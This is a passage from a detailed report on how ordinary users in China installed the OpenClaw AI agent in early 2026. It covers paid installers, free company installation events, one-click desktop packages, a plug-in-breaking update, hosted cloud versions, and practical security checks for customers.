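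Many others had no task in mind. Several programmers told Hao that customers had seen OpenClaw online and wanted it installed out of curiosity. Zhu Feng, an entrepreneur quoted in the same report, thought ordinary people would do better to learn the AI tools they already had than to spend 500 yuan. He pointed out that what the agent can do depends on the choice of model and settings, and that some online platforms obstruct automated use. An installer can adjust the model and settings but can't help if the shop owner's sales platform blocks the agent.

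Customers who expected a finished assistant were quickly disappointed. Less than two hours after one of A-Cong's visits, the client complained that OpenClaw was "stupid" because it could not complete a simple search. KrASIA treats this as a beginner's misunderstanding, since a fresh installation has few skills and no information about its owner's work. But the search may have failed simply because nobody had added the separate key for web search, even if the agent was otherwise working.

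They also gave little thought to security. A-Cong said that several of his e-commerce and media clients never mentioned it, and some asked him to install the agent directly on their personal computers. Installers who wanted good reviews had little reason to bring it up.

### Free events and JD's service

Tencent's installation day in Shenzhen on 6 March was originally meant for its own staff. Zhong Yucheng, who runs the company's lightweight cloud business, explained how it came about in an interview with 36Kr on 12 March, which Cheng wrote up in *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*. On 1 March, Zhong's unit offered employees several hundred free trial vouchers for OpenClaw, which were all claimed in less than 20 seconds. Colleagues then wanted to know how to install it, so the team planned a session on the plaza outside the headquarters and later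 opened it to the public. A teaser video released two days before the event spread much further than the team expected.

The organisers started with ten volunteers, who had an hour or two of training. They doubled the number after the video and brought in nearly ten more people on the day, when the queue began forming at 9 a.m. They had planned on five minutes per visitor, but with explanations and debugging the average was 20 to 30 minutes. The volunteers completed more than 500 installations. Zhong said about 80% of visitors had no technical background. The visitors included a retired engineer in his sixties, a mother with a pushchair and some primary school pupils.

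His numbers are believable. Five hundred installations at 20 to 30 minutes each take 167 to 250 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of 30 volunteers. The numbers are also another check on the 260,000-yuan story, because Tencent needed about 30 people for a full day to do nearly as many installations as it would take to earn that sum, even though its customers came to them.

If nearly 1,000 people queued, only about half left with a working agent. They paid nothing for the installation, but many would have bills later. China Innovation Watch quotes Tencent's documentation, which says that the OpenClaw application is free, while servers and model use "are billed based on actual usage." Zhong said that his team held the session partly because installing OpenClaw on a cloud server takes more explaining than installing it locally. Asked whether the day was marketing for Tencent's other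 products, he said the team had not thought that far ahead. That may well be true of the original plan, but by the time there was a teaser video, the company clearly wanted an audience.

Baidu's event in Beijing on 11 March offered the same terms. Both events suited people who lived nearby and could spare most of a day. They were much less useful to people in small towns, or to anyone whose agent stopped working the following week, when the volunteers had gone back to their jobs.

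The online retailer JD.com offered remote installation and promised to finish it within 30 minutes on Windows. An experienced technician could probably manage that, since Tencent's briefly trained volunteers took about as long. But users told 36Kr that after a 30-minute installation, debugging took another day or two, which JD's promise didn't cover. JD's main advantage over a stranger on Xianyu was that customers would know which company to complain to.

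KrASIA advised asking a trusted programmer friend or using an installation package from a legitimate company. A friend is the better choice for anyone who has one, because a friend will probably still be available to help two weeks later. A-Cong's own agent began crashing frequently about two weeks after he installed it, and each repair often took him two to three hours. A customer with the same fault would have needed a second visit.

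### How to check the work

A customer can check most of an installation without understanding the commands, and should do so before paying in full. The checks below assume a setup like the shop owner's, with a rented Chinese model and a Feishu bot.

1. Agree on one real task beforehand, such as putting this week's refund requests into a spreadsheet. The job is done when the agent completes that task on the customer's own data, not when it returns a greeting.

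2. Stay and watch. Sun Linjun, chief executive of the software company Intelligence Indeed, told 36Kr that users should follow everything an installer does in real time, above all during remote control. When a remote session ends, the customer should close the remote-control program and remove it or change its password.

3. Choose the computer with care. 36Kr recommends a spare machine with no important files on it, or a virtual machine, which is a separate simulated computer inside the real one. An installer who puts the agent on the family laptop without asking has made an important decision for the customer.

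4. Ask the installer to run the built-in checks. Besides `openclaw doctor`, *OpenClaw Docker* lists `openclaw status` and `openclaw health` for the gateway. The customer should then send a message from the browser page and another from the phone, restart the computer, and send both again. A setup that works only until the first restart is a common fault, and the installer would otherwise be gone before anyone noticed.

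5. Try every skill the price included. The customer who paid 800 yuan would have discovered the missing keys in a few minutes. It is also worth asking where each skill came from, since China's national internet emergency centre advised users to install add-ons only from trusted sources and to turn off their automatic updates.

6. Find out who owns the model account. It should be in the customer's name and linked to the customer's phone number, with a spending limit and no automatic renewal. If the price includes a month of tokens, as it did in the 499-yuan visit, the agent may be running on the installer's key. In that case the installer can cut it off at any time, and the customer needs to know what happens when the month ends.

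7. Replace the keys after the installer has left. The customer creates a new API key on the provider's website, enters it in OpenClaw, checks that the agent still answers, and deletes the old key. The installer has also seen the Feishu App Secret, so the customer should reset that as well and enter the new one. Anyone who finds this too difficult can do it during the visit, with the installer explaining and looking away from the screen.

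8. Check who can reach the gateway. Its access code is in a settings file called `openclaw.json`, and the customer should change it if the installer has seen it. The list of approved devices should contain only the customer's own. The customer should also ask directly whether the gateway accepts connections from the public internet, which the emergency centre warned against. If the agent runs on a rented server, the server account and its password must belong to the customer too.

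9. Get a short written record. It should name the accounts, the OpenClaw version, the skills and the folders the agent can open, and explain how to stop the agent, update it and remove it. It should also state how long the installer will fix faults for free. "Free 24/7 problem solving" is worth little if the seller's Xianyu account disappears in April.

Few customers in March could have written such a list, and an installer with several orders a day had no reason to give them one. The seventh check matters most because an installer who keeps a working key can continue spending the customer's money after the visit.

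## The one-click packages for Windows and Mac

In early March 2026, Chinese technology companies began giving away most of what the technicians were selling. They released one-click packages, which are ordinary Windows or Mac installers that include an agent, its runtime and a preset model. Alibaba opened QoderWork to the public on 3 March. Tencent released WorkBuddy on 9 March and announced a test of QClaw on 10 March, the same day that Zhipu released AutoClaw. Demand for paid help was still growing when the packages began to appear. Chen reported in *Tencent launches WorkBuddy AI agent as OpenClaw craze spreads* that by 5 March daily sales of OpenClaw services on Xianyu had risen 150% in a month.

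### How a package replaces the manual steps

The runtime is the simplest part. The company puts a working copy inside the installer, so the package works even if the laptop has the wrong version of Node or none. Tencent promises on its QClaw page that the program handles "every dependency, runtime, and future update" without a terminal window. The user also avoids npm and GitHub, where many downloads from inside China stalled.

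A login replaces the API key. The user signs in to the company's app, which sends requests to a model under that account, and the company deducts credits for them. New users get some free credits, so they can start using the agent before paying. Each company sets the value of its own credits, so Tencent's 5,000 free credits are not necessarily worth more than Zhipu's 2,000.

Linking a chat app was the longest job in the manual installation, and it was where the packages saved the most work. *Install OpenClaw in 1 Minute and Deploy It to Feishu*, a post on the blog Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, describes how AutoClaw does it. When the user presses a button for automatic configuration, AutoClaw carries out the steps that the shop owner had to do herself. It opens Feishu's developer site, creates the app, grants the permissions and sets up the connection. After about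 two and a half minutes, the bot appears in the user's chat list.

The package also starts the background process. AutoClaw's settings show whether the gateway is connected and which port it uses, and include a reconnect button, according to *One-Click Installation with AutoClaw*, a guide from the Chinese learning community Datawhale. If another program is using the port, AutoClaw tries neighbouring ones. The "Launch at Login" switch does roughly what the `--install-daemon` flag did in the terminal. The laptop still has to stay awake, so Tencent later added a "Keep Awake" mode to QClaw.

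QClaw installs updates automatically, while AutoClaw has a "Check for Updates" button on its settings page. Both methods are easier than updating from the terminal, but users get a new version only when the company behind the package has prepared one.

### Which packages contain OpenClaw

QClaw and AutoClaw are wrappers that run the original OpenClaw and add an installer, a model and a friendlier interface. When QClaw was first reported on 8 March, CnTechPost's *Tencent tests QClaw to ride global OpenClaw wave* described it as a package based on OpenClaw that Tencent had simplified and fitted with Chinese models rather than rewritten. Tencent's *Changelog* for the international edition confirms this, listing an upgrade of the "OpenClaw core" to v4.5, presumably OpenClaw's 2026.4.5 release.

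WorkBuddy is a separate agent that can use OpenClaw's skills. The team behind CodeBuddy, Tencent's AI coding tool, built it on CodeBuddy's architecture, and the two products share accounts and billing. A skill is mostly written instructions, so another agent with similar tools can follow it fairly easily. The press called WorkBuddy "the Tencent version of OpenClaw", but that description fits QClaw much better.

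QoderWork is also a separate agent. It grew out of Qoder, Alibaba's coding tool, and has its own catalogue of skills. Alibaba started testing it on 30 January, the day Steinberger settled on the name OpenClaw, so it is unlikely to have begun as a response to the Chinese craze for OpenClaw.

Either kind might suit a beginner who wanted to put refunds in a spreadsheet. But the commands and settings files in an OpenClaw tutorial would not work in WorkBuddy or QoderWork. A wrapper also inherits OpenClaw's faults as well as its improvements, which became important in the last week of March.

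### QoderWork

Alibaba opened its package, QoderWork, first. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity* (2026), the company announced the full release on 3 March, after nearly five weeks of invitation-only access. Qoder's release notes (2026) date the new version one day earlier. It ran on Windows 10 or later and macOS 14 or later, whereas the February release had supported only Macs.

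QoderWork runs its tasks in a virtual machine with the runtime already installed. This avoids conflicts with other software on the laptop and keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the system. Users chose between a cheaper Standard model tier and a stronger Flagship tier. Qoder promised that sensitive data "never leaves your device". As with the original, that may be true of the files, but the metered tiers suggest that the text goes to models on Alibaba's servers.

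At launch QoderWork could read and edit Excel and Word files directly, but it could not connect to a chat app. Qoder added support for DingTalk, Feishu and WeChat on 26 March, though users still had to set up a bot. Before then, the shop owner could not have messaged QoderWork from the train, and being able to do that was a large part of the appeal of "raising a lobster".

Beginners no longer had to deal with Node errors, but the software they were using was still unfinished. New users were supposed to receive trial credits, and on 5 March Qoder fixed a fault that had kept some of them from getting any. Other fixes that week covered crashes at startup, a model list that sometimes failed to load, and first messages that occasionally didn't appear. Qoder lists 18 dated releases for March, including four on 5 March.

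QoderWork gained the ability to see the screen and operate ordinary programs much later, on 28 May for Macs and 3 June for Windows. Alibaba has since combined QoderWork with two of its other agents, Mulerun and Wukong, in a workplace product called QwenWork.

### WorkBuddy

Tencent released WorkBuddy on Monday 9 March, after testing it internally since 6 February. CnTechPost's *Tencent debuts WorkBuddy as easy-to-use version of OpenClaw* reported that more than 2,000 non-technical employees had used it for data analysis and office work. That is a decent test of whether non-programmers can operate the agent, but a weaker test of the setup, because a Tencent employee who gets stuck can ask a colleague.

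The app came with more than 20 packs of skills and let users in China switch between five Chinese model families: Hunyuan, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Anyone in the country who downloaded it received 5,000 free credits, with no invitation needed. At launch, it connected to WeCom (Tencent's workplace chat app), QQ, Feishu and DingTalk. It could also connect directly to ordinary WeChat by 18 March, when Sun (2026) reported the feature for TMTPost.

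According to Tencent Cloud, WorkBuddy requires Windows 10 or 11, or macOS 10.15 or later, so it runs on much older Macs than QoderWork does. *Step‑by‑Step Guide to Install, Log In, and Extend WorkBuddy (Tencent’s AI Assistant)*, on the blog Su San Talks Tech, lists one installer for Windows and two for Macs, one for each type of processor. Someone who buys a second-hand Mac might not know which to choose.

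After installation, the user logs in by scanning a code with WeChat and sees three modes. "Ask" answers questions and can only read files. "Plan" also reads files and writes a detailed plan. "Craft" can change files and run commands on the computer. Su San Talks Tech recommends that users who are unsure keep the automatic setting, but notes that the "Claw" tab, where the user controls the agent from a phone, starts in Craft. A beginner who goes straight to this much-discussed feature therefore starts in the most powerful mode.

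### QClaw

Tencent announced its test of QClaw on 10 March, two days after the first press report. According to CnTechPost's *Tencent expands desktop AI lineup with QClaw following WorkBuddy debut*, QClaw's main attraction is remote control through WeChat, the app that nearly everyone in China has on their phone. QClaw also worked with QQ during the test. Testers needed an invitation code.

QClaw did not run on Windows at first, though early descriptions of it as a package for personal computers could suggest that it did. *Download + how-to* (2026), a page on an unofficial QClaw site, recorded that Tencent's official page offered two Mac packages on 10 March and marked the Windows version "coming soon". The site has no connection with Tencent, but any visitor to the official page could see what was on offer, and there was no obvious reason to invent a missing version.

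On 10 March, QClaw was available only for Macs. It ran on Windows by 5 April, the date of a Tencent guide that explains how to run the Windows installer, and Tencent's announcement of 21 April names both systems. The Windows version may have come out when QClaw opened to the public on 20 March, but CnTechPost's *Tencent opens QClaw to public testing amid fierce AI rivalry* (2026) mentions no operating system in its report of the opening.

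On 20 March Tencent dropped the invitation code and increased the number of channels to five: WeChat, WeCom, QQ, Feishu and DingTalk. It also added a screen for switching recurring tasks on and off, and an animated "Pixel Studio" that shows what the agent is doing. Sun describes QClaw as a free product meant to get ordinary people used to agents, while Tencent charged for its business services.

Tencent (2026) counted more than 80 "feature iterations" of the program in the first month of the public test. The download catalogue of the software company Nero lists thirteen Windows versions, from 0.1.6 to 0.1.21. An international test, again by invitation, followed on 21 April with 20,000 places in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

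### AutoClaw

Zhipu's AutoClaw ran on Windows and macOS from its release on 10 March, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches AutoClaw for one-click local AI deployment to rival tech giants*. On that day, a Windows user who specifically wanted OpenClaw without using the terminal or needing an invitation could use AutoClaw but not QClaw.

Users needed a Chinese phone number to register. Datawhale lists a limited-time gift of 2,000 credits for new users, who could then buy more without a subscription. The preset model was Pony-Alpha-2, which Zhipu had tuned for OpenClaw tasks. CnTechPost reported that only selected users could try it at launch, but Datawhale describes it as the default for everyone, so Zhipu may have widened access after launch. Users could also connect DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax or another model, but they needed an API key to do so.

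Zhipu advertised more than 50 ready-made skills. Datawhale found 95 in the package, of which about 52 had everything they needed to run. The advertised figure was therefore fair, but nearly half the skills a beginner would see in the full list needed something more before they would work.

Many of the technicians' customers had wanted the agent but had no task for it. AutoClaw helped them with four preset agents, three of which came with half-written requests. In one, the user fills in a stock and a time of day, and the agent reports the closing price daily. Another has the agent find five popular Xiaohongshu posts about lobsters and put them into an Excel file on the desktop. Neither is especially useful, but a newcomer can see from them what a workable request looks like.

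*Install AutoClaw in One Minute*, a post from Old Zhang's AI Learning, estimated that AutoClaw had turned a half-day installation into three steps, and called it indispensable. The post also warned against unvetted skills and complained that 30 yuan a day had not been enough to run OpenClaw. AutoClaw eased the cost problem by accepting models from other suppliers, and the blogger managed to connect free ones from the model service Ollama. According to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, the package also came with two free Zhipu models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.7-FlashX, which were enough for light tasks.

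AutoClaw keeps its files in a separate folder from OpenClaw's and can import settings, conversations and skills from an existing OpenClaw installation. Someone who had paid a technician to install OpenClaw in February could therefore switch to AutoClaw without starting over.

### DuMate and 360's Security Claw

Baidu later released DuMate for companies. The Chinese news site DoNews reported the release on 22 March and described DuMate as the first Chinese "lobster" product for businesses that runs on the user's own machine. It had a sandbox, controls over what the agent may do, approval of individual operations, and built-in support for office software. DuMate may be a wrapper around OpenClaw, since the headline called it a "full-strength" OpenClaw, but the headline alone isn't enough to confirm it because Chinese journalists were calling almost any agent a lobster that month.

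The security company Qihoo 360 released a client called Security Claw (安全龙虾) in mid-March. Nero lists a Windows version with models from sixteen suppliers, more than 13,000 skills and a connector for Chinese chat apps. The download is free, but the user pays for the agent's work in credits called "computing beans" (算力豆).

A company's mistake in a one-click installer can reach every computer that runs it, whereas a careless user installing OpenClaw manually exposes only one. Within days of Security Claw's release, people online reported that its installer contained a private key, the secret file that 360's servers use to prove their identity. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the leaked key matched the certificate. Anyone who had the key and could redirect a user's internet traffic could have posed as 360's server, read the user's requests or perhaps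 sent out a false update. A replacement certificate appeared on 16 March, and 360 told the press that the leak was a mistake made during the release. DomainTools did not establish that anyone had exploited it.

### The shop owner tries QClaw

Suppose the owner of the small online shop wants to control her Windows laptop through WeChat. If she visits the QClaw page on 10 March, she cannot use QClaw, because there is no Windows version and she has no invitation code. A friend with a Mac and an invitation code can download the package, drag it into his Applications folder, enter the code, and scan a QR code with WeChat.

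She tries again in early April, when the code is no longer necessary and the Windows version is out. The steps here are based on Tencent's *QClaw Setup Guide* (2026), which is in English and covers both WeChat and Telegram, on the assumption that the mainland version works in much the same way. She runs the installer, clicks "Next", accepts the suggested location, clicks "Install" and creates an account. To connect WeChat, she scans a code, which should take about 30 seconds. Telegram users have to create a bot and copy its token, as they would with OpenClaw itself.

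QClaw then shows its settings. The guide recommends a medium risk threshold, with the user's approval required for high-risk actions. It also recommends letting the agent read and change the Documents and Downloads folders, but only read the desktop. She accepts all this and tries the guide's four test messages. In the first three, she asks what the agent can do, asks for its dashboard and asks about the weather. The last, "Organize my downloads folder", is her first real task. It should work because the agent can read and change that folder.

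Her refund spreadsheet is harder. Email access is optional in QClaw, so she has to find it and turn it on before the agent can read her customers' messages. The recommended setting also stops the agent from saving the finished file to her desktop, where the original put it, so she has to change the setting or look in Documents instead. Both limits are sensible and quick to change, but she has to understand what the agent is trying to do before she can tell which permission is missing.

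AutoClaw users could run into the same conflict. Datawhale recommends a setting that confines the agent to its working folder, but the preset request about Xiaohongshu posts has the agent save a file to the desktop. If a beginner turned on the setting and then tried the request, it would probably fail.

### What the packages left to the user

Companies sold the packages as "zero deployment", meaning that users would not have to set up a runtime, server or configuration before first use. The table compares four packages on that promise, using the companies' own pages, CnTechPost, Nero, Sun, Datawhale and Su San Talks Tech.

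| Setup step | QoderWork | WorkBuddy | QClaw | AutoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime and agent | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Getting in | User signs in with a Qoder account | User scans a code with WeChat | User registers; invitation code required until 20 March | User registers with a Chinese phone number |
| Model | Preset; user picks a tier | Preset; user can switch between five families | Preset; user can add another | Preset; user can add another with an API key |
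| Free use at first | Trial credits | 5,000 credits | Free in March | 2,000 credits |
| Chat app | None until 26 March; user then sets up a bot | User scans a code for WeChat | User scans a code for WeChat | User scans a code for Feishu; the rest is automatic |
| File access | User gives permission | User authorises folders and picks a mode | User chooses folders and approval rules | User chooses whether to confine the agent to one folder |
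| Skills | User installs them from a marketplace | More than 20 packs included; user adds others | User adds them from ClawHub or GitHub | 95 included, about 52 ready to run |

The promise holds completely in the first row. None of the four packages required Node or a terminal, and none required an API key with the preset model. To set up the original OpenClaw with a Chinese model and Feishu, the shop owner needed four accounts, three credentials and two codes. With AutoClaw she needed a phone number and her existing Feishu login. Even if the advertised times are somewhat optimistic, the packages save a great deal of time and work, and they replace most of what a technician did in a 500-yuan visit.

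The advertised times are hard to compare. Tencent gave 20 seconds for QClaw in March, three minutes in its April announcement and five minutes in its guide. These probably don't contradict each other, because the shortest covers only the installation, while the longest includes setting up an account and a chat app and sending a test message. Tencent's claim that QClaw works "first try, every time" is harder to defend, since its guide advises users to restart the computer and try again if the installation fails.

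The entries further down the table require more steps from the user. Some of these steps were temporary or commercial. For example, Tencent was free to drop its invitation code at any time, and did so after ten days. The need for credit is more lasting, because anyone who wants more than a free model has to pay once the allowance runs out.

No company can know in advance which folders a user wants the agent to access. A package could skip the question by granting access to everything, but this would make it more dangerous while making it look easier to use. The better packages prompted users to choose. A literal "zero-touch" setup would therefore be a bad product for anyone with customer records on their laptop, and the settings left in the table are partly a point in the packages' favour.

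The Feishu setup had the opposite problem. AutoClaw granted the bot's permissions for users, who no longer had to paste in the list and so might never see it. They might not know that AutoClaw's bundled Feishu skills could reach their documents and their organisation's wiki. One of the skills could also change other people's access.

The promise was accurate about installation, but much less accurate about the steps between installation and a first useful result. A beginner with a package could be chatting with an agent within minutes, but to get the refund spreadsheet, she still had to decide what the agent could read, whether it needed another skill, and what to do when the credits ran out.

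### How an OpenClaw update broke plug-ins in March

A plug-in, unlike a skill, is program code that runs inside OpenClaw. Channels are often plug-ins. On 22 March, WeChat's developers released an official one called ClawBot, which let people running the original OpenClaw reach their agent through WeChat. Two days later, DoNews reported that a major OpenClaw update had disabled many plug-ins, including ClawBot. OpenClaw's developers had rebuilt the plug-in system and promised a quick fix.

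Two separate faults seem to have caused the problem. The published package lacked some files that earlier releases had included, among them bundled plug-ins and parts of the browser dashboard. OpenClaw could also treat a leftover mention of a missing plug-in in the settings as a fatal error, which stopped the repair commands from running. According to the notes for version 2026.3.23, reproduced in NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.3.23* (2026), the developers restored the files, added a check to block any future release without them, and changed how OpenClaw handles a missing plug-in.

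The repair release did not help ClawBot. OpenClaw had moved or removed some of the functions that outside plug-ins relied on, so each plug-in's developers had to adapt their code. Song (2026), in *OpenClaw Upgrade*, describes fixing the WeChat plug-in by hand on 24 March. One error message reported a missing function, which had only supplied a folder for temporary files. Song redirected six references to functions that had moved, wrote replacements for others and added a missing component, changing ten files in all. Song also had to remove a setting that made OpenClaw reinstall the plug-in at every restart, which would have erased these changes.

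Song also warns readers against version "2026.2.22", in which the dashboard wouldn't open. Song probably meant 2026.3.22, since the next day's release restored that version's missing dashboard files.

A beginner could not have done this repair, and an installer who had learned from other people's posts probably couldn't have either. More people could follow Song's general advice, which is to copy the whole `.openclaw` folder before updating, check the gateway first and the plug-ins afterwards, and look for complaints about a new release before installing it. The practical choice for someone who had just connected WeChat and knew nothing about version numbers was to wait.

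A wrapper gave its users some protection from this kind of failure. Tencent chooses which version of OpenClaw goes into QClaw, so it can test an update first and hold it back if the WeChat link stops working. Users of the original who typed `openclaw update` that week had no such check. The protection depends on how careful the company is, and a wrapper's users also have to wait for security fixes. Version 2026.3.23 also included a security fix that required a login for parts of the gateway that had been open to anonymous visitors. A company that skipped the release to avoid trouble with plug-ins would have left that gap open, unless it copied the fix into its own version.

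WorkBuddy and QoderWork did not contain OpenClaw's plug-in system, so the update could not break them in this way. However, their users relied on Tencent or Alibaba alone, and if either company stopped developing its agent, no outside project would continue the work.

WeChat's developers adapted their plug-in. Its later documentation, on the code-hosting site GitLink, requires OpenClaw 2026.3.22 or newer and recommends 2026.5.12 or newer. Users of the original OpenClaw could stay on an old version to avoid another failure, but then they could not install the current WeChat plug-in.

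## Hosted versions and why companies gave the setup away

People who did not want to install anything could rent an agent that ran on a company's server. They used these hosted versions through a browser or a phone app, so their own computer could be old or switched off. Tencent offered the first in January, before any of the desktop packages came out. By 14 March, according to Fortune (2026), the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had all adopted OpenClaw or a spinoff.

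### From a rented server to a browser tab

Tencent Cloud rents out small, cheap servers under the name Lighthouse. In late January it added a template for OpenClaw, which was then still called Clawdbot. Customers who picked the template got a new server with Linux, Node and the agent already installed. According to Tencent Cloud's first guide, the template worked only on servers in Hong Kong and abroad. The buyer still had to log in to the server and go through the setup menus in a terminal. The guide connects the agent to Discord, although it says that its Chinese readers hardly ever use the chat apps that OpenClaw supported.

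The template soon improved. Tencent Cloud's later guide, *Mastering OpenClaw*, describes a version that let customers choose a server in mainland China and do most of the setup on a settings page. Customers no longer had to deal with Node, npm and WSL2, but they still had to create an API key, paste it in, and enter a bot's App ID and App Secret. The key and the bot gave beginners at least as much trouble as the steps the template removed. Installing the template on a server that a customer already rented erased everything on it.

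Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, announced Kimi Claw on 15 February, according to Dataconomy. This hosted version also handles the API key for the user. The user signs in to the Kimi website, clicks "Create" and waits about a minute, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Claw* (2026), or a few minutes, according to its *Product overview*. The model and web search are then ready, but the user still needs a paid membership and has to connect a chat app in the settings. People who already ran OpenClaw at home could link it to Kimi for free.

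MiniMax added MaxClaw to its agent website on 26 February, according to GMT8 Press' *Minimax launches MaxClaw* (2026). TestingCatalog's *MiniMax launches managed always-on MaxClaw AI Agent* describes the setup as logging in, pressing a button and connecting a messaging app. MiniMax's *AI Agents Reimagined for Non-Technical Users* promises a working agent in ten seconds, presumably not counting the time needed to connect the messaging app.

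ByteDance followed on Monday 9 March with ArkClaw, from its cloud unit Volcano Engine (also called Volcengine). According to CnTechPost's *ByteDance joins OpenClaw race with launch of cloud-based ArkClaw* (2026), users opened a web page and could choose among several Chinese models. ArkClaw already worked with Feishu's official plugin, so users did not have to set permissions repeatedly. Subscribers to Volcano Engine's Coding Plan, a monthly package of model use, got access first, and those on its Pro tier paid nothing extra. Samer's *ByteDance Launches ArkClaw*, a post first published on a competing host's website, gives the price as 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month.

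Two days later Baidu introduced DuClaw, which also ran in the browser and needed no server or API key. TechNode's *Baidu launches zero-deployment OpenClaw service DuClaw* (2026) reported that the service could not yet connect to messaging apps.

Alibaba's JVS Claw was made for people who wanted to do everything on a phone. It reached the app stores on 12 March, and CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches JVS Claw mobile app to capture China's agentic AI market* (2026) reported that each tester could create one bot and got 8,000 free credits, valid for 14 days. Testers needed an invitation code until 25 March. CnTechPost's *Alibaba expands AI reach with public launch of JVS Claw* (2026) reported that after that, subscribers got their own cloud computer and were not billed separately for the model.

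| Hosted version | Opened | Price at first | Storage | Where the user gives instructions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse template | Late January | From a few tens of yuan for the server; model use extra | Depends on the server | Discord in the first guide; later also QQ, WeCom, DingTalk and Feishu | Tencent Cloud |
| Kimi Claw | 15 February | Part of the Allegretto membership and higher ones | 40 GB | Kimi website, Telegram and others | Moonshot AI |
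| MaxClaw | 26 February | $19 a month | 50 GB | MiniMax website, Telegram, Discord, Slack | MiniMax |
| ArkClaw | 9 March | 9.9 yuan a month | Depends on the tier | Browser, Feishu and others | CnTechPost, Samer |
| JVS Claw | 12 March | Free in the test; seven-day trial from 25 March | 5 GB | Phone app | CnTechPost |

The MaxClaw entries come from MiniMax's English page, and the apps listed there would not have helped a shop owner who works in Feishu. ArkClaw was the easiest of the five for such an owner to use in her daily work.

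### What changes when the agent runs on a server

Suppose the shop owner rents ArkClaw and is on the train again, this time with her laptop switched off at home. The agent can still search her email because the mailbox is online and she has given it access. It finds the refund requests and saves the spreadsheet on its own cloud disk, and she can download it from there.

The next day she wants to compare the refunds with supplier invoices, which she keeps in a folder on the laptop. A desktop package could open that folder, but with ArkClaw she has to upload the invoices first. ArkClaw also can't operate the accounting program on her laptop. Volcano Engine gives the agent a "cloud PC", a remote computer with its own browser, but her programs and logins are not on it.

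Moonshot AI offers users the same choice, and its *Deploy OpenClaw in seconds* recommends the user's own computer for managing local files and the cloud for keeping data isolated and the agent always available. A package was better for people who wanted an agent to tidy their downloads folder, while a hosted version suited those who mostly worked with email and websites.

The isolation protects the shop owner's original files. If the agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong folder, she loses only the copies she uploaded. Tencent Cloud points out that OpenClaw's community advises against putting the agent on a main computer. But isolation doesn't protect her mailbox, which a hosted agent can damage as easily as one on her laptop. Volcano Engine's engineers told Caixin that moving OpenClaw to the cloud doesn't remove the risks by itself, and that the host also needs isolated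 networks, sandboxes and logs of what the agent did. A subscriber paying 9.9 yuan a month has no practical way to check whether the host has these.

ByteDance trusted its own hosted version more than anything employees might install themselves. TechNode's *ByteDance issues internal OpenClaw security rules, launches ByteClaw* (2026) reported that the company's security team told staff to prefer approved tools such as ByteClaw, which is built on the business edition of ArkClaw. That edition lets an employer control who logs in and what each agent may do, but individual subscribers had nobody to set those limits for them.

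The other main advantage of hosting is that OpenClaw can run day and night without depending on a laptop that may fall asleep, although not every rented computer stays on automatically. Wuying, the Alibaba team behind JVS Claw, also rents out cloud desktops on which customers can run OpenClaw. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Deploy OpenClaw (Clawdbot) on Wuying Workspace*, these can hibernate after the user disconnects, and the bot may then stop answering in DingTalk or Feishu. To prevent this, the user has to turn off hibernation in the settings.

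Hosting also gives the company control over files that the original would keep on the user's own computer. The agent's notes, its old conversations and the shop owner's spreadsheet are stored on Volcano Engine's disks. Samer writes that ByteDance deletes a customer's data within 24 hours if the subscription lapses. That claim comes from a competitor with an interest in making the policy sound bad, so it is worth checking against the current terms. Volcano Engine documents ways to back up an agent and download its conversations, but the customer has to use them before the subscription ends. With a desktop package, running out of credit stops the model, but the files stay on the user's computer.

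A hosted agent costs money every month, even if its owner never uses it. The desktop packages charged only for model use beyond the free allowance. For someone who was curious about OpenClaw but had no regular task for it, this was a good reason to choose a package.

### Servers, tokens and a place in the chat app

Cloud companies had good reason to give the setup away, because people who can't install OpenClaw don't rent servers or buy tokens to run it. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) reported on 9 March that Tencent, ByteDance and others were using free installation and tutorials to attract cloud customers. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) repeats TMTPost's comparison with PHS, a mobile phone service that China Telecom sold in the early 2000s. PHS was cheap to join, though not the best service available,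 and China Telecom then collected monthly fees from its users.

Selling tokens could bring in more money than renting out servers because agents use so many tokens. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that an agent can need five to thirty times as many tokens for a task as a chat conversation does. A model company could therefore earn as much from one person with a busy agent as from a group of chatbot users.

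Moonshot seems to have gained the most relative to its size. Its Kimi K2.5 model brought in more money in 20 days than the whole company did in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. A source at the company told Caixin that the OpenClaw boom had sharply increased its number of subscribers. However, K2.5 also had customers who never used OpenClaw, and neither report counts them separately.

ByteDance's figures are larger and harder to connect with the craze. Caixin reported that its Doubao models processed 120 trillion tokens a day in March, twice as many as three months earlier. Doubao is also ByteDance's mass-market chatbot, and many businesses use the models for other purposes, so agents may account for only a small part of the increase. But ByteDance clearly wanted that part to grow. By May, Volcengine was offering ArkClaw buyers 50 million trial tokens a month.

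The chat apps were valuable because people in China open WeChat, QQ, Feishu or DingTalk all day, and the company that owns each app decides which agents can work inside it and how easily. Feishu began broadcasting daily OpenClaw tutorials on 6 March, according to Caixin's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026). Feishu also greatly raised the number of free requests an agent could make to it. Tencent made OpenClaw easier to connect to QQ on 7 March and to WeCom on 9 March.

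An agent that works in one of these apps also tends to store its output there. *China's OpenClaw Craze Amid Tencent's Launch of Related Products* (Sun, 2026) describes how OpenClaw could write its results directly into WeCom's spreadsheets. After keeping records that way for a few months, a firm would find it harder to move its staff to Feishu or DingTalk.

The companies were less protective of their own models. ArkClaw worked with Kimi, MiniMax and GLM as well as Doubao, and the models TechNode names for DuClaw all come from Baidu's competitors. Tencent's Lighthouse settings page also had fields for the rival chat apps DingTalk and Feishu. A cloud company still charges for hosting when a customer picks another company's model, and refusing the popular ones would have sent customers to another host.

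### How Tencent's products fit together

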